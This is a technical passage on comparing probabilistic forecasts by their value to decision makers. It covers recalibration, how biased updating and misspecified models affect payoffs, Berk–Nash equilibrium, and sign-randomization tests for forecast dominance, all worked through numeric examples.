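Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that, for a choice between two actions, no rule that uses only the forecast does better than acting on the recalibrated forecast. If κ(q) never falls as q rises, moving the threshold works just as well. At a price of 90 cents, B's user could decide to buy only when the forecast exceeds 0.95, which never happens. Moving the threshold saves no effort, because finding the right one still requires knowing κ. It can also fail when κ(q) falls as q rises. In the wind example, model B gives the rainier west-wind days a lower forecast than the east-wind days, so no minimum forecast would select only the west-wind days.

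Recalibration can't separate cases that share a forecast. Suppose B's recalibrated forecast is 0.8 for a group of cases, half of which are certain to turn out positive and half of which have a 60% chance. Someone who could tell them apart would buy 90-cent tickets on the certain ones and gain 10 cents on each. The recalibrated model's user sees a forecast of 0.8 for every case, which is too low to justify paying 90 cents, and so buys none.

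The loss from such lumping depends on more than the variance of the true probabilities within the group. If 80% of these cases had a true probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.4, the average and the variance would be the same as before, but nobody could profit at 90 cents by telling the cases apart. For this reason, Perez-Lebel and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on this loss instead of a formula. They use estimates of the calibration loss and the lumping loss to judge whether simple recalibration is enough or a model needs further training.

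A careless correction can also destroy information. *Beyond calibration* (2022) shows that recalibration leaves the variation within groups unchanged if it maps each forecast to its true frequency or maps different forecasts to different values. Other corrections can merge groups. For example, putting all of model A's cases into one wide bin would turn its forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 into a constant 0.5. The new forecast would be perfectly calibrated, but its user would gain nothing from 50-cent tickets, while A's user gains 5 cents.

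### When more information lowers the payoff

Extra information raises the information term or leaves it unchanged. It can also raise the calibration loss, and for someone who misreads the information, that loss may grow by more than the information term does.

Whitmeyer gives an example with two equally likely states. An action pays 20 in the good state and loses 30 in the bad one, so it's worth taking only if the good state has a probability above 60%. Someone without further information declines and earns zero. Now suppose a bad test result proves that the state is bad, while a good result raises the probability of the good state to 9/16, about 56%. Declining is still correct after either result, so the test's information is worth nothing for this decision. But someone who overreacts to a good result and raises the probability to 5/8 takes the action and loses 1.875 on average. Good results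 occur eight times in nine, so the average loss is 1.67 per test, all of it calibration loss. Raising the stakes increases this loss without limit.

Underreaction is safer. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, and later Luca Braghieri, showed that someone whose belief always ends up between the prior and the correct belief never does worse than with no information. This follows quickly from applying the condition for fixed forecasts after each signal.

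This also corrects an example in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*. It rains on half of all days, and a forecaster gives rain a 99% chance before every wet day and a 1% chance before every dry one. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* states that this forecaster is worse than a constant forecast of 50% in some decisions. That can't happen, because both of the forecaster's probabilities lie between 50% and the truth. If a ticket pays $1 when it rains, users of both forecasts buy every day at prices below 1 cent and never buy at prices above 99 cents. In between, the first forecaster's user buys on exactly the wet days, which is the best possible choice. The claim would hold for a forecaster who gave 100% and 0% and was right 99% of the time, because the user would lose money on tickets priced at 99.5 cents.

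A person who underreacts can still do worse with more information. In another example by Whitmeyer, with the same action, a detailed report leads to a correct belief of 0, 5/8 or 7/8 with equal probability. A coarse report merges the two higher grades, which gives a correct belief of 3/4. A person who updates correctly earns 5 on average with either report. Suppose someone moves only halfway from the prior to the correct belief. With the coarse report, this person reaches 5/8 after good news, takes the action and still earns 5 on average. With the detailed report, the person reaches only 9/16 after the middle grade, which is too low to act, so the average falls to 4.58, a calibration loss of 0.42.

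*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) extends the split to data that someone else will use, such as a regulator with a fixed test. The expected loss equals the loss under the best use of the data plus an "incompatibility cost" for the rule actually applied. When the rule depends only on the correct belief, more informative data never lowers the expected payoff if and only if the payoff from following the rule is a convex function of that belief. The halfway updater fails this condition because they take the action only once the correct probability reaches 0.7, where the expected payoff jumps from 0 to 5.

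In one of the paper's simulations, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods before a sceptical consumer decides whether to accept it. The consumer suspects four of the batch's 16 zones and must be 80% sure that the batch is good. One inspection plan was designed as if the manufacturer would decide, so it stopped once the manufacturer's decision was settled. The consumer accepted fewer than 1% of the batches, and the average loss was 0.648, worse than the 0.524 from inspecting at random until the budget ran out. A plan trained on the consumer's actual rule cut the loss to 0.265 and made 96% of its first five inspections in the four suspect zones.

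### Which ways of updating are safe

Whitmeyer asks which rules for updating beliefs guarantee that more information never lowers the true expected payoff, whatever the decision. He concentrates on rules that turn each correct belief into a belief that doesn't depend on which source of information led to it. With three or more states, the only continuous rules that give this guarantee are Bayes' rule and holding the same belief whatever the signal, in which case information has no effect.

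With two states, a continuous rule is safe if and only if it puts a floor and a ceiling on otherwise correct beliefs. For example, someone who updates correctly but never goes below 20% or above 80% acts like a perfect updater who never considers actions suited only to near-certainty. This person's payoff is still a convex function of the correct belief, so more information can't lower it.

The proof uses the fact that a convex function can't jump except at the edge of its domain. Suppose a rule turns a correct belief x into a different belief y. Take two actions that are equally good at y but not at x. If the rule turned correct beliefs very close to x into anything other than y, some such pair would make the person switch actions there, and the true payoff would jump. The rule must therefore turn all correct beliefs near x into y, and the region of beliefs it turns into y can end only at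 y itself, where it makes no mistake. A single point can divide the line of beliefs over two states but not the triangle of beliefs over three, so with three states the region covers the whole triangle. The continuity condition matters only for beliefs that rule out some state.

These results exclude most of the updating biases that economists study, including raising likelihood ratios to a power. They imply only that extra information harms people with these biases for some decision and some pair of sources, not that every extra piece does.

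The answer changes if the person's own beliefs are used to evaluate the payoff as well as to choose the action. Whitmeyer proves that more information then never looks worse to the person, and looks strictly better in some decision, exactly when the distortion scales and shifts the correct beliefs by fixed amounts without merging any of them. Moving halfway to the correct belief is such a distortion. A person who updates this way values the detailed report at 1.46 and the coarse one at 0.83, but actually earns 4.58 from the detailed report and 5 from the coarse one. A person can therefore consistently welcome extra information that makes their decisions worse.

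Yang and Yang show that, even in a narrower class of problems, payoffs can reproduce Blackwell's order for people who misread signals only if their updating is "divisible". Yang and Yang describe this condition as essentially Bayesian.

### Recalibrating people's judgements

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, published in November 2026, separates information from calibration to find out what people learned from an AI system. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They made 100 judgements with feedback, then 100 while seeing the predictions of a neural network that was right about 94% of the time, and finally some without either. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were less confident than its accuracy justified. Another saw recalibrated probabilities,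 and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The average squared gap between its judgements and the true frequencies fell from 0.063 to about 0.041, but hardly changed in the other groups. The share of correct classifications rose by about three percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between groups.

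People may have improved by making all their judgements less extreme, or by learning which cells they could be more certain about. To separate these explanations, the researchers recalibrated each person's judgements from before and after the practice and compared the results by Blackwell's order. They fitted the true log-odds that a cell was a blast as a straight-line function of the log-odds the person reported. If someone only shrinks every judgement by a common factor in log-odds, recalibration undoes the change, so the recalibrated judgements stay the same.

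After practice, the recalibrated judgements were slightly more spread out in all three groups, by about the same amount. The group that saw the cautious probabilities lost less payoff to miscalibration than before, but gained little more information than the other groups. A hospital that could recalibrate everyone's judgements would therefore gain little extra from showing trainees those probabilities, though a trainee who must act alone would benefit.

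The evidence for this is suggestive. The researchers didn't preregister the Blackwell comparison, and they judged it from a graph, without a statistical test. The evidence also relies on the straight-line form, which wouldn't have reversed the change exactly if people had learned to avoid extreme answers while leaving moderate ones alone.

### The data that recalibration needs

Recalibration requires a record of past forecasts paired with outcomes. The simplest method sorts the forecasts into bins and replaces each forecast with the share of positive outcomes in its bin. In a bin of 100 cases with a true frequency of 0.8, that share is typically within about 0.04 of the true frequency. Narrower bins contain fewer cases, so their shares are less precise, but wider bins merge forecasts with different true frequencies. If every bin held a single case, every share would be 0 or 1, and even random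 forecasts would look perfectly informed.

Fitting the correction on one set of cases and scoring it on another avoids this illusion. *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs* (2026) does this for short-range frost warnings. The network's training weighted frost and non-frost cases differently, so its raw probabilities were unreliable. The researchers fitted a non-decreasing correction curve on separate validation data, then calculated the value of the warnings with and without the correction for 25 ratios of protection cost to frost damage, from 0.02 to 0.50.

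A correction also relies on future cases resembling past ones. Bröcker notes that weather forecasters can build large archives because they issue forecasts for long periods under roughly stable conditions. A company forecasting the success of a new kind of product has no such archive. Even a good archive can become misleading when the mix of cases changes. Suppose that half the cases behind a forecast have a true probability of 1 and half have 0.6, so the recalibrated forecast is 0.8. If the cases with probability 1 later make up only a quarter of the group, the correct value falls to 0.7, although the probability of each case is unchanged.

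## Models that learn from data

Many models contain numbers that are estimated from data. An insurer might assume, for example, that claims arrive at a constant rate and estimate that rate from past records. Such a model is a family of models, one for each possible rate, and its long-run payoff depends on which member the learner eventually acts on. If the family doesn't contain the true distribution, the learner usually settles on the member that fits best, even though another member may have a higher payoff.

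### The member that learners settle on

In 1966 Robert Berk proved that a Bayesian learner whose models are all wrong comes to believe in the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Halbert White later showed that maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the data the highest probability, converges to the same model.

The law of large numbers explains this. Suppose a Bayesian compares two members, q and r, after n outcomes. The logarithm of the odds in favour of q equals its starting value plus the sum of log[q(y)/r(y)] over the outcomes y. Each term in the sum has the expected value

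E_p[log q(y)] − E_p[log r(y)] = D(p‖r) − D(p‖q).

If q has the smaller divergence, the log-odds in favour of q over r grow in proportion to the number of observations n, so the belief in r shrinks exponentially. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the odds in favour of the 0.45 model over the 0.9 model grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 38 tosses.

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, prove the result for families with continuous parameters, as long as the learner doesn't rule out any parameter value in advance. In one of their examples, a learner tosses a fair coin but allows only heads probabilities of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and ends up certain that the probability is 0.6.

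A learner may never settle on one model if two fit equally well. If a coin is fair but the learner's only two models put the probability of heads at 0.25 and 0.75, each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail divides them by three. The log-odds follow a random walk without drift, so the learner swings forever between being nearly certain of one model and nearly certain of the other. Whenever heads have outnumbered tails so far, a learner who started with even odds buys 60-cent tickets that pay $1 on heads, and loses 10 cents on each on average. The share of time that heads lead doesn't converge, so the learner's average payoff doesn't either.

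Such ties are rare. Without them, the long-run expected payoff of a family is V(q\*), where q\* is the member with the smallest divergence. Divergence doesn't depend on payoffs, so q\* can lead to the best choice in one decision and not in another. Suppose a repair service gets no calls on half of all days and four calls on the other half. The owner fits a Poisson distribution, a one-parameter family for counts. The best-fitting member has the same mean as the data, two calls a day, so it leads to the best choice whenever payoffs are linear in the number of calls. But it puts the probability of a day without calls at only 14%. The owner would therefore refuse to pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on such days, although its expected payoff is 50 cents. The Poisson distribution with a mean of one fits worse, but it puts that probability at 37% and leads to the right choice.

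### Adding members to a family

We can compare two families by the limits their learners settle on. If one learner settles on q and the other on r, the first does at least as well in every decision in the long run if and only if q lies on the straight line from r to the truth.

A larger family of models can lead to a lower payoff. If a learner allows only the 0.9 model for the 70% coin, it buys 50-cent tickets on heads and gains an average of 20 cents per ticket. If it also allows the 0.45 model, it settles on that model, stops buying tickets, and gains nothing.

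The larger family can't be worse in every decision, though. Its limit has a divergence no higher than that of the smaller family's limit, and one forecast can outperform another only if its divergence is strictly lower. In this example, the learner who allows both models does better when tickets cost 80 cents.

For a coin, adding a model does no harm in any decision if the new limit is on the same side of the truth as the old one and closer to it, as when someone adds a 0.8 model to the 0.9 one. With three or more outcomes, added models rarely meet the line condition. Someone who allows only r and the midpoint forecast for the first football match settles on the midpoint. If they add the close forecast, which fits better, they end up paying 34 cents for draw tickets worth 30.

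### Ranking learners by speed

Some learners reach the truth despite their errors. They all eventually make the best choice, so their long-run behavior doesn't distinguish them, but some make more mistaken choices along the way. Frick and colleagues rank these learners by how quickly their mistaken choices become rare.

In their basic setting, an unknown state is either high or low, like the ability of the person taking a test in the earlier example. Signals arrive one after another, and each is an independent draw from the true probabilities μ(x) for that state. The learner has the correct prior but may misread the signals, and faces a decision after T of them. Let ℓ(x) be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the learner attaches to signal x, which is positive if the learner takes x as evidence for the high state. If ν(x) is the share of signals equal to x, the learner's log-odds in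 favour of the high state are

prior log-odds + T·Σ_x ν(x) ℓ(x).

As T grows, the learner becomes convinced of the high state if the sum is positive and of the low state if it is negative. If the sum is zero, the signals don't help the learner tell the states apart.

For each state, Frick and colleagues look for the least surprising way for this confusion to arise:

w(state) = the smallest value of Σ_x ν(x) log[ν(x)/μ(x)] among all shares ν with Σ_x ν(x) ℓ(x) = 0.

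They minimize the KL divergence between the shares of signals and the true probabilities in that state, which is small when those shares could easily come up by chance. The *efficiency index* w is the smaller of the two states' minimum values.

The index determines payoffs when T is large because, by Sanov's theorem, the probability of signals that mislead the learner shrinks roughly like e^(−wT). The expected loss is this probability multiplied by the payoff lost through the mistake. The payoff lost does not change with T, so a faster exponential decline eventually outweighs any difference in the size of that loss. If one learner has a higher index than another, it has a strictly higher expected payoff once T is large enough, in every decision problem where no action is best in both states. How large T has to be depends on the problem.

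For learners who interpret signals correctly, the index is the same as one that Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith introduced in 2002 to rank sources of information that people can consult many times.

### A large bias that beats a small one

In the ability test, a good result has a probability of 80% if ability is high and 20% if it is low. A learner who raises the likelihood ratio to the power c after good results and d after bad ones can't tell high ability from low when the share of good results is d/(c + d).

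For a correct updater, both powers are 1, the share is one half, and the index is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223. For the powers that Mobius and colleagues estimated, 0.27 and 0.17, the share is 0.386. A person of low ability gets 39% good results by luck more often than 50%, so the index is only

0.386 log(0.386/0.2) + 0.614 log(0.614/0.8) ≈ 0.092.

In the long run, each extra result cuts the chance of a mistake by about 20% for a correct updater and by about 9% for this biased learner, so the biased learner needs about 2.4 times as many results to make mistakes equally rare.

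The index depends only on the ratio of the two powers. Someone who uses a power of 0.1 for both kinds of result hardly reacts to any single one, but has the same index as a correct updater. Someone who uses 1 for good results and 0.9 for bad ones makes only small errors, but has a lower index of 0.188. If high and low ability are equally likely beforehand, these learners guess wrongly with the following probabilities:

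| Results seen | Correct updating | Both powers 0.1 | Powers 1 and 0.9 | Powers 0.27 and 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 25 | 0.037% | 0.037% | 0.081% | 0.87% |

Underreacting equally to good and bad results does little harm in the long run because the errors offset each other as results accumulate. Frick and colleagues prove that a biased learner matches the index of someone who updates correctly only if the bias raises the likelihood of every signal to the same power. Even a large bias of this kind therefore eventually does less harm than a small bias of any other kind.

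Ranking people by how fast they learn can reverse the ranking for a single signal. After one result, someone with powers of 0.27 and 0.17 does at least as well in every decision as someone who uses 0.1 for both. After enough results, the person who uses 0.1 does better in every nontrivial decision, but that can take a long time. Suppose a ticket costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if ability is high. The person who uses 0.1 doesn't buy until good results outnumber bad ones by 16, and starts to do better on this ticket only after about 80 results. By then, both people lose less than a thousandth of a cent on average. The ranking by speed therefore matters little in practice for decisions like this one, though it matters early on in the guessing game.

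Misreadings can't offset each other if they all lean the same way. Frick and colleagues give the example of partisans who tilt all news towards one conclusion. A stronger tilt doesn't raise the expected payoff in any decision, however many signals there are.

A learner with a strong enough bias becomes certain of the wrong state. In the ability test, a learner whose power for good results is more than four times the power for bad ones becomes certain of high ability even if it is low. Among such learners, slower ones do better because they take longer to reach the wrong conclusion. For example, someone with powers of 1 and 0.2 eventually does better than someone with powers of 1 and 0.1.

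### A family that contains the truth can learn more slowly

Frick and colleagues also consider learners who are unsure how to interpret the signals. Such a learner has a set of possible signal probabilities and learns about them and the state at the same time. Even if the set includes the true probabilities, this learner can do worse than one who is certain of false ones.

For example, suppose a cautious person allows for two versions of the ability test: the true one and an easier one that gives good results for 90% of people with high ability and 40% of people with low ability. If about 61% of the results are good, this person can't tell whether someone with high ability did badly on the true version or someone with low ability did well on the easier one. The index is 0.092.

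A dogmatic person is certain that the test gives good results to 85% of people with high ability and 25% of people with low ability. Both figures are wrong. This person can't tell high ability from low ability when 57% of the results are good. A person of high ability, who gets 80% good results on average, is less likely to fall to 57% than to 61%, so the dogmatic person has a higher index, 0.138.

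Both people eventually learn the true state, but after enough results the dogmatic one has a higher expected payoff in every nontrivial decision. This is true even if the cautious person was 99% sure of the true version at the start, because the index doesn't depend on initial beliefs. The cautious person's index can't be lower than the index for the worst member of the family alone, which is 0.035 here. Frick and colleagues compare the effect to overfitting, in which a model with too many variables for the amount of data makes worse predictions.

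### Learning from payoffs instead of fit

The coin learner who settles on the 0.45 model is updating correctly by Bayes's rule, so a better result requires a different rule. Massari and Newton propose one based on payoffs. The learner keeps a weight for each model and, after every outcome, multiplies it by e raised to the payoff that acting on the model would have earned. A model's weight is then proportional to its starting weight times e raised to its total payoff. By the law of large numbers, the learner eventually settles on the model in the family with the highest long-run expected payoff, which in the guessing game is the 0.9 model.

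If the payoff is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the outcome, this rule is the same as Bayes's rule. Massari and Newton give the example of an investor with this payoff, who has logarithmic utility and divides all their money between a security that pays on heads and one that pays on tails. The best share to put on heads is the probability of heads, and the model that fits best also gives the highest payoff.

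Their formal definition divides each weight by a sum over possible outcomes. This sum differs between actions, but the proof that the rule finds the model with the highest payoff leaves it out. The sum makes no difference in the guessing game, but it would for the umbrella commuter. If it rained on 20% of days, the rule with the sum would favour a model that leads the commuter to carry the umbrella, though leaving it at home loses less on average. Basing the weights on payoffs alone avoids the problem.

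Even then, the rule finds the best model only for the decisions that generated the payoffs. For example, someone who learned from guessing tosses to use the 0.9 model would lose money by using it to buy 80-cent tickets.

### Conservative updating

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a rule that doesn't use payoffs at all. After each observation, the learner moves only part of the way towards the belief that Bayes's rule recommends:

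new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian belief.

The fraction γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n. The learner's forecast is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by its belief in each. Bervoets and colleagues prove that this forecast converges to the mixture of the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For the coin, the learner eventually puts weight 5/9 on the 0.9 model and 4/9 on the 0.45 model. Its forecast is then exactly 0.7, so it does at least as well as the Bayesian in every decision.

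To see why, suppose that the learner's current forecast for heads is m. On average, one toss changes the Bayesian belief in a model with heads probability q in proportion to

0.7·q/m + 0.3·(1 − q)/(1 − m) − 1.

If m is 0.7, no model gains on average, whatever its q. Models with a higher q gain when m is below 0.7, which raises the forecast, and lose when m is above 0.7. Bayes's rule has the same average effect, but single tosses move beliefs so much that random swings overwhelm it. With small steps, the swings average out.

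The improvement can be large when the models leave out a connection between variables. In an example by Bervoets and colleagues, a person believes that diet and sleep are independent causes of health, although diet also affects sleep. A Bayesian whose models all make this assumption never learns that diet and sleep are correlated, but the conservative learner's forecasts become correct because any correlated distribution is a mixture of uncorrelated ones.

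With two outcomes, the forecast that the conservative learner settles on does at least as well as the Bayesian's in every decision. Either the truth lies between the most extreme models and the conservative learner finds it, or both learners settle on the same extreme model. With three or more outcomes, if the truth is not a mixture of the models, the conservative learner's forecast still fits at least as well as the Bayesian's, but it need not lie on the line from the Bayesian's to the truth. In that case, Bervoets and colleagues say only that the conservative learner does better in some decisions, such as those that reward forecasts by a score.

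The conservative learner can also do worse than a Bayesian when payoffs depend on a hidden state. Suppose a signal has a true probability of 2/3 in the actual state, but the learner thinks its probability is 90% in that state and 10% in the other. A Bayesian becomes certain of the actual state. The conservative learner's belief in it converges to 17/24, or 71%, because that makes the forecast of the signal correct. This learner would refuse to pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar in the actual state, even though the ticket is certain to pay. If the learner had the two signal probabilities backwards, the Bayesian would become certain of the wrong state, while the conservative learner would still give the actual one a probability of 29%.

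Underreaction alone doesn't produce the improvement. Someone who raises each likelihood to a constant power below one before updating also underreacts, but settles on the same model as a Bayesian. The results are theorems about idealized learners, not evidence about how well people do. Still, the rule Bervoets and colleagues study assumes that learners underreact more as they see more observations, and they cite a 2019 review by Daniel Benjamin that found this pattern in people.

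### When actions affect the data

So far, decision makers have seen the same outcomes whatever they chose. But a firm sees its sales only at the price it charges, so its choice of price affects what it learns.

In 2016, Esponda and Pouzo introduced *Berk–Nash equilibrium* for such situations. In this equilibrium, people choose the best actions under their beliefs and believe only in the best-fitting models, as Alice does in the coin example, but the best-fitting models are now those that best fit the data people's actions produce.

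In an example from Massari and Newton, a monopolist can charge $2 or $10. Average sales are 34 units at $2 and 2 units at $10, so the low price earns $68 and the high one $20. The monopolist believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside these ranges.

If the monopolist always charges $2, the line with a = 40 and b = 3 fits perfectly. It implies sales of 10 units at $10, which would earn $100, so the monopolist raises the price. At $10, only 2 units sell. Every line that fits those sales implies that $2 would earn between $53 and $60, so the monopolist lowers the price again. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, the monopolist charges $2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3. Both prices seem to earn $66.67 under this belief. The monopolist's actual average is also $66.67,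 which is $1.33 less than it would earn by always charging $2.

A Berk–Nash equilibrium describes a point where behaviour could settle, but some learners never settle. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study Thompson sampling, a common method in online experiments. In each period, the decision maker draws a model at random according to current beliefs and acts on it. With two models that recommend different actions, there are three possibilities:

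- If each model fits better on data from the action it recommends, the decision maker eventually locks in one of them, perhaps the wrong one. Chance determines which.
- If one model fits better whatever the action, the decision maker settles on that model.
- If each model fits worse on data from the action it recommends, beliefs fluctuate forever.

The monopolist's price can fluctuate endlessly. Suppose that the monopolist uses Thompson sampling and considers only two lines, one with a = 40 and b = 3, and one with a = 33 and b = 3.1. The monopolist charges $10 after drawing the 40 line, but sales at $10 match the 33 line. It charges $2 after drawing the 33 line, but sales at $2 match the 40 line. If sales vary around their average with a variance of 1, a period at $2 raises the log-odds in favour of the 40 line by 25.9 on average, and a period at $10 lowers them by 32. Neither line stays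 favoured in the long run, so these changes must balance, and the monopolist charges $10 about 45% of the time. Average earnings are about $46.50 a period, much less than the $68 from always charging $2.

*How to Pick a Model if You Must* shows that Berk–Nash equilibrium is the only rule for selecting actions and beliefs that satisfies eight requirements and two technical conditions. One requirement is that a person with one correct model and one incorrect model should believe the correct one when they have only one available action and nothing at stake. Massari and Newton's payoff-based rule doesn't meet this requirement, because no model earns more than another when all payoffs are zero.

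### Which wrong models survive

Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 survey takes people's models as fixed. It describes two questions that researchers have only begun to answer: which wrong models last, and how people should make decisions when they know their models are only approximations. Studies of which models last have used either payoffs or fit as the test.

*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) summarizes Drew Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani's account, in which a large population has reached a Berk–Nash equilibrium and a small group begins to consider additional models. Models that lead to actions with higher payoffs become more common. Fudenberg and Lanzani give conditions under which the equilibrium withstands such groups.

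The coin shows that a wrong model can survive this kind of competition unless its error lowers people's payoffs in the decisions they actually face. Suppose that people play the guessing game and allow only the 0.9 model. A group that also allows the 0.45 model earns less and shrinks. A group that also allows the true probability of 0.7 learns it, but has no advantage because it makes the same guesses as everyone else. If people bought 80-cent tickets instead, the group that learned the truth would stop buying, while everyone else would keep losing 10 cents a ticket on average. The family that includes 0.7 would then spread.

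In games with several players, a player can earn more with a wrong model than with the correct one. Suppose two firms without costs sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output. If both understand the market, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If one firm mistakenly believes producing 1/2 is best, a rival who understands the market responds by producing 1/4. The mistaken firm then earns 1/8, more than the 1/9 it would earn with the correct model.

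He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, study when such errors can spread among people who face several possible games and learn from data within their own models. He and Libgober give conditions under which no single fixed mistaken belief does better than the correct model across the games, but a wrong family of beliefs does. One such family resembles an illusion of control, in which people think outcomes depend only on their own actions. They draw a different inference from the data in each game, and each inference leads them to the commitment that works best against an opponent with the correct model.

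He and Libgober also find models that do badly when few people use them and well when many do. People with such a model learn partly from encounters with one another, and these can lead them to more profitable beliefs. A small-scale trial could therefore underestimate how well the model would do if most people used it.

Ba studies an agent who uses one model at a time and compares its fit with a rival's. The agent switches when the data are sufficiently more probable under the rival than under the current model, and payoffs play no role in the comparison. Ba asks which models can last against every possible rival, including the true one. Such a model must allow a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which the agent's beliefs exactly match the outcomes of the actions they take but may be wrong about other actions. The agent's behaviour must also have some chance of settling at this equilibrium.

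Ba's test and the payoff comparison can disagree in either direction. In the guessing game, the 0.9 model earns as much as the truth but fails Ba's test, because the data eventually show that 0.7 fits better. A very pessimistic investor who stays out of the stock market passes Ba's test, because the returns on their safe investments never contradict their pessimism, though they may be missing large gains. A very optimistic investor buys shares and gradually learns the true returns. Ba also finds that overconfidence is more likely to last than underconfidence when people attribute surprising results to something else, such as a teammate's ability.

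Whether the agent keeps the model also depends on how firmly the agent believes it at the start. If the agent's prior is less firm, Ba can always construct a rival that makes the agent abandon a wrong model. If the agent can compare any number of rivals at once, it may abandon even the true model, because a rival may fit the data better by chance. Ba's results hold again if the agent considers a limited number of rivals and requires strong enough evidence before switching.

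## Testing outperformance on observed outcomes

Every condition for outperformance involves the true distribution, which is unknown. We can use a record of forecasts and outcomes instead, as we used the commuter's diary of wet and dry days for a single decision. This works even if every model compared is wrong.

### Estimating payoffs from a record

Suppose that models A and B gave probabilities aᵢ and bᵢ in case i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. With n cases, A's estimated lead at a ticket price of t is

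L(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − t)·[1{aᵢ > t} − 1{bᵢ > t}].

This is the threshold condition with the expectation replaced by an average over the record. A case contributes to the average only if t lies between the two forecasts, because otherwise both users make the same choice.

As with recalibration, the cases must be new to both models. In their study of recession forecasts, Ehm and Krüger (2017, *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*) ensure this by using a statistical model whose coefficients are re-estimated every quarter from only earlier data.

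Future cases must also resemble the recorded ones. Krüger and Ziegel require the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes to stay the same over time. *Murphy Diagrams* notes that this rules out trends, structural breaks and seasonal patterns. The record should also include outcomes for cases where a model's user would not have acted. A bank that learns about repayment only from the loans it granted can't score a model on the applicants it turned away.

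Sometimes a study ends before all the outcomes are known. If researchers follow patients for a year, they don't know when the remaining patients will relapse, but they know whether each patient relapsed within any shorter period. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* therefore scores forecasts only at thresholds up to the end of follow-up.

Here is a record of four days:

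| Day | A's chance of rain | B's chance of rain | Weather | A's lead on that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | rain | 1 − t at prices from 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | dry | t at prices from 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | dry | t at prices from 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | rain | −(1 − t) at prices from 0.7 to 0.9 |

Over the first three days, A's user does at least as well as B's at every price. Once the fourth day is included, B's user does better on tickets that cost between 80 and 90 cents, so the ranking no longer holds.

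As in a Murphy diagram, only the forecast values and the prices just below them need checking. With n cases, that takes at most 4n calculations. Ehm and colleagues show that for forecasts of a quantile, the observed outcomes must be checked too.

Among the ten forecasters of 21 events, only three pairs can be ranked. Forecaster 3 outperforms forecasters 6 and 8, and forecaster 5 outperforms forecaster 10. Forecaster 10 still ties for the best score at thresholds above 0.91. A different set of 21 events could easily have produced other pairs.

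### Sampling error at one price and at all prices

At a single price, the usual standard error applies to the average difference in payoff. In the wind example, A's user leads by 15 cents a day on 65-cent tickets. The daily difference has a standard deviation of 50 cents, so its average over 100 independent days has a standard error of 5 cents. If the true lead were one cent, with the same daily variation, it would take about 10,000 days for the lead to equal two standard errors.

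Ehm and colleagues draw a 95% confidence band around the difference between two curves, calculating the band separately at each threshold. They use it to compare forecasts of US inflation over 129 quarters from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers. The professionals do better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, possibly because the consumers' forecasts were more accurate during the high inflation before 1992. But the band includes zero at every threshold, so the difference is not statistically significant at any of them.

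Testing the models separately at each threshold raises the risk of a false alarm. If two models were equally good, 20 independent tests with a 5% risk each would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 250 thresholds, a one-sided test then requires a lead of about 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.6. That is stricter than necessary, because tests at neighbouring thresholds use mostly the same cases and give nearly the same result.

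### Sign randomization

Ehm and Krüger propose a test that takes this overlap into account. The null hypothesis is that one forecast outperforms the other, meaning that its average expected score is at least as good at every threshold. Each expected score is conditional on what was known before the case, and the average is over the cases in the record.

The test statistic measures how badly the record violates the hypothesis. It can be the second forecast's largest lead at any threshold, or the area between the curves where the second forecast leads. To find out how large the statistic could be by chance, the test swaps the two forecasts in each case independently with probability one half. Each swap applies to all thresholds at once, which preserves the overlap between them. The test repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of rounds in which the statistic is at least as large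 as in the actual record.

Four days allow only 16 patterns of swaps, so we can check them all. To test the hypothesis that B outperforms A, we use A's largest total lead, which is 80 cents at a price just below 40 cents and comes from days 2 and 3. Only the four patterns that leave both of those days unswapped produce a lead that large, so the p-value is 4/16, or 25%. To test the hypothesis that A outperforms B, we use B's largest lead, which is 20 cents at a price of 80 cents. Fifteen of the 16 patterns give B a lead at least that large at some price, so the p-value is 94%. Four days are too few to reject either hypothesis.

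The test needs no statistical model of how forecasts and outcomes arise, but its large-sample theory requires that the data's statistical behavior stabilize as the record grows and that forecasts not be too concentrated around a few values.

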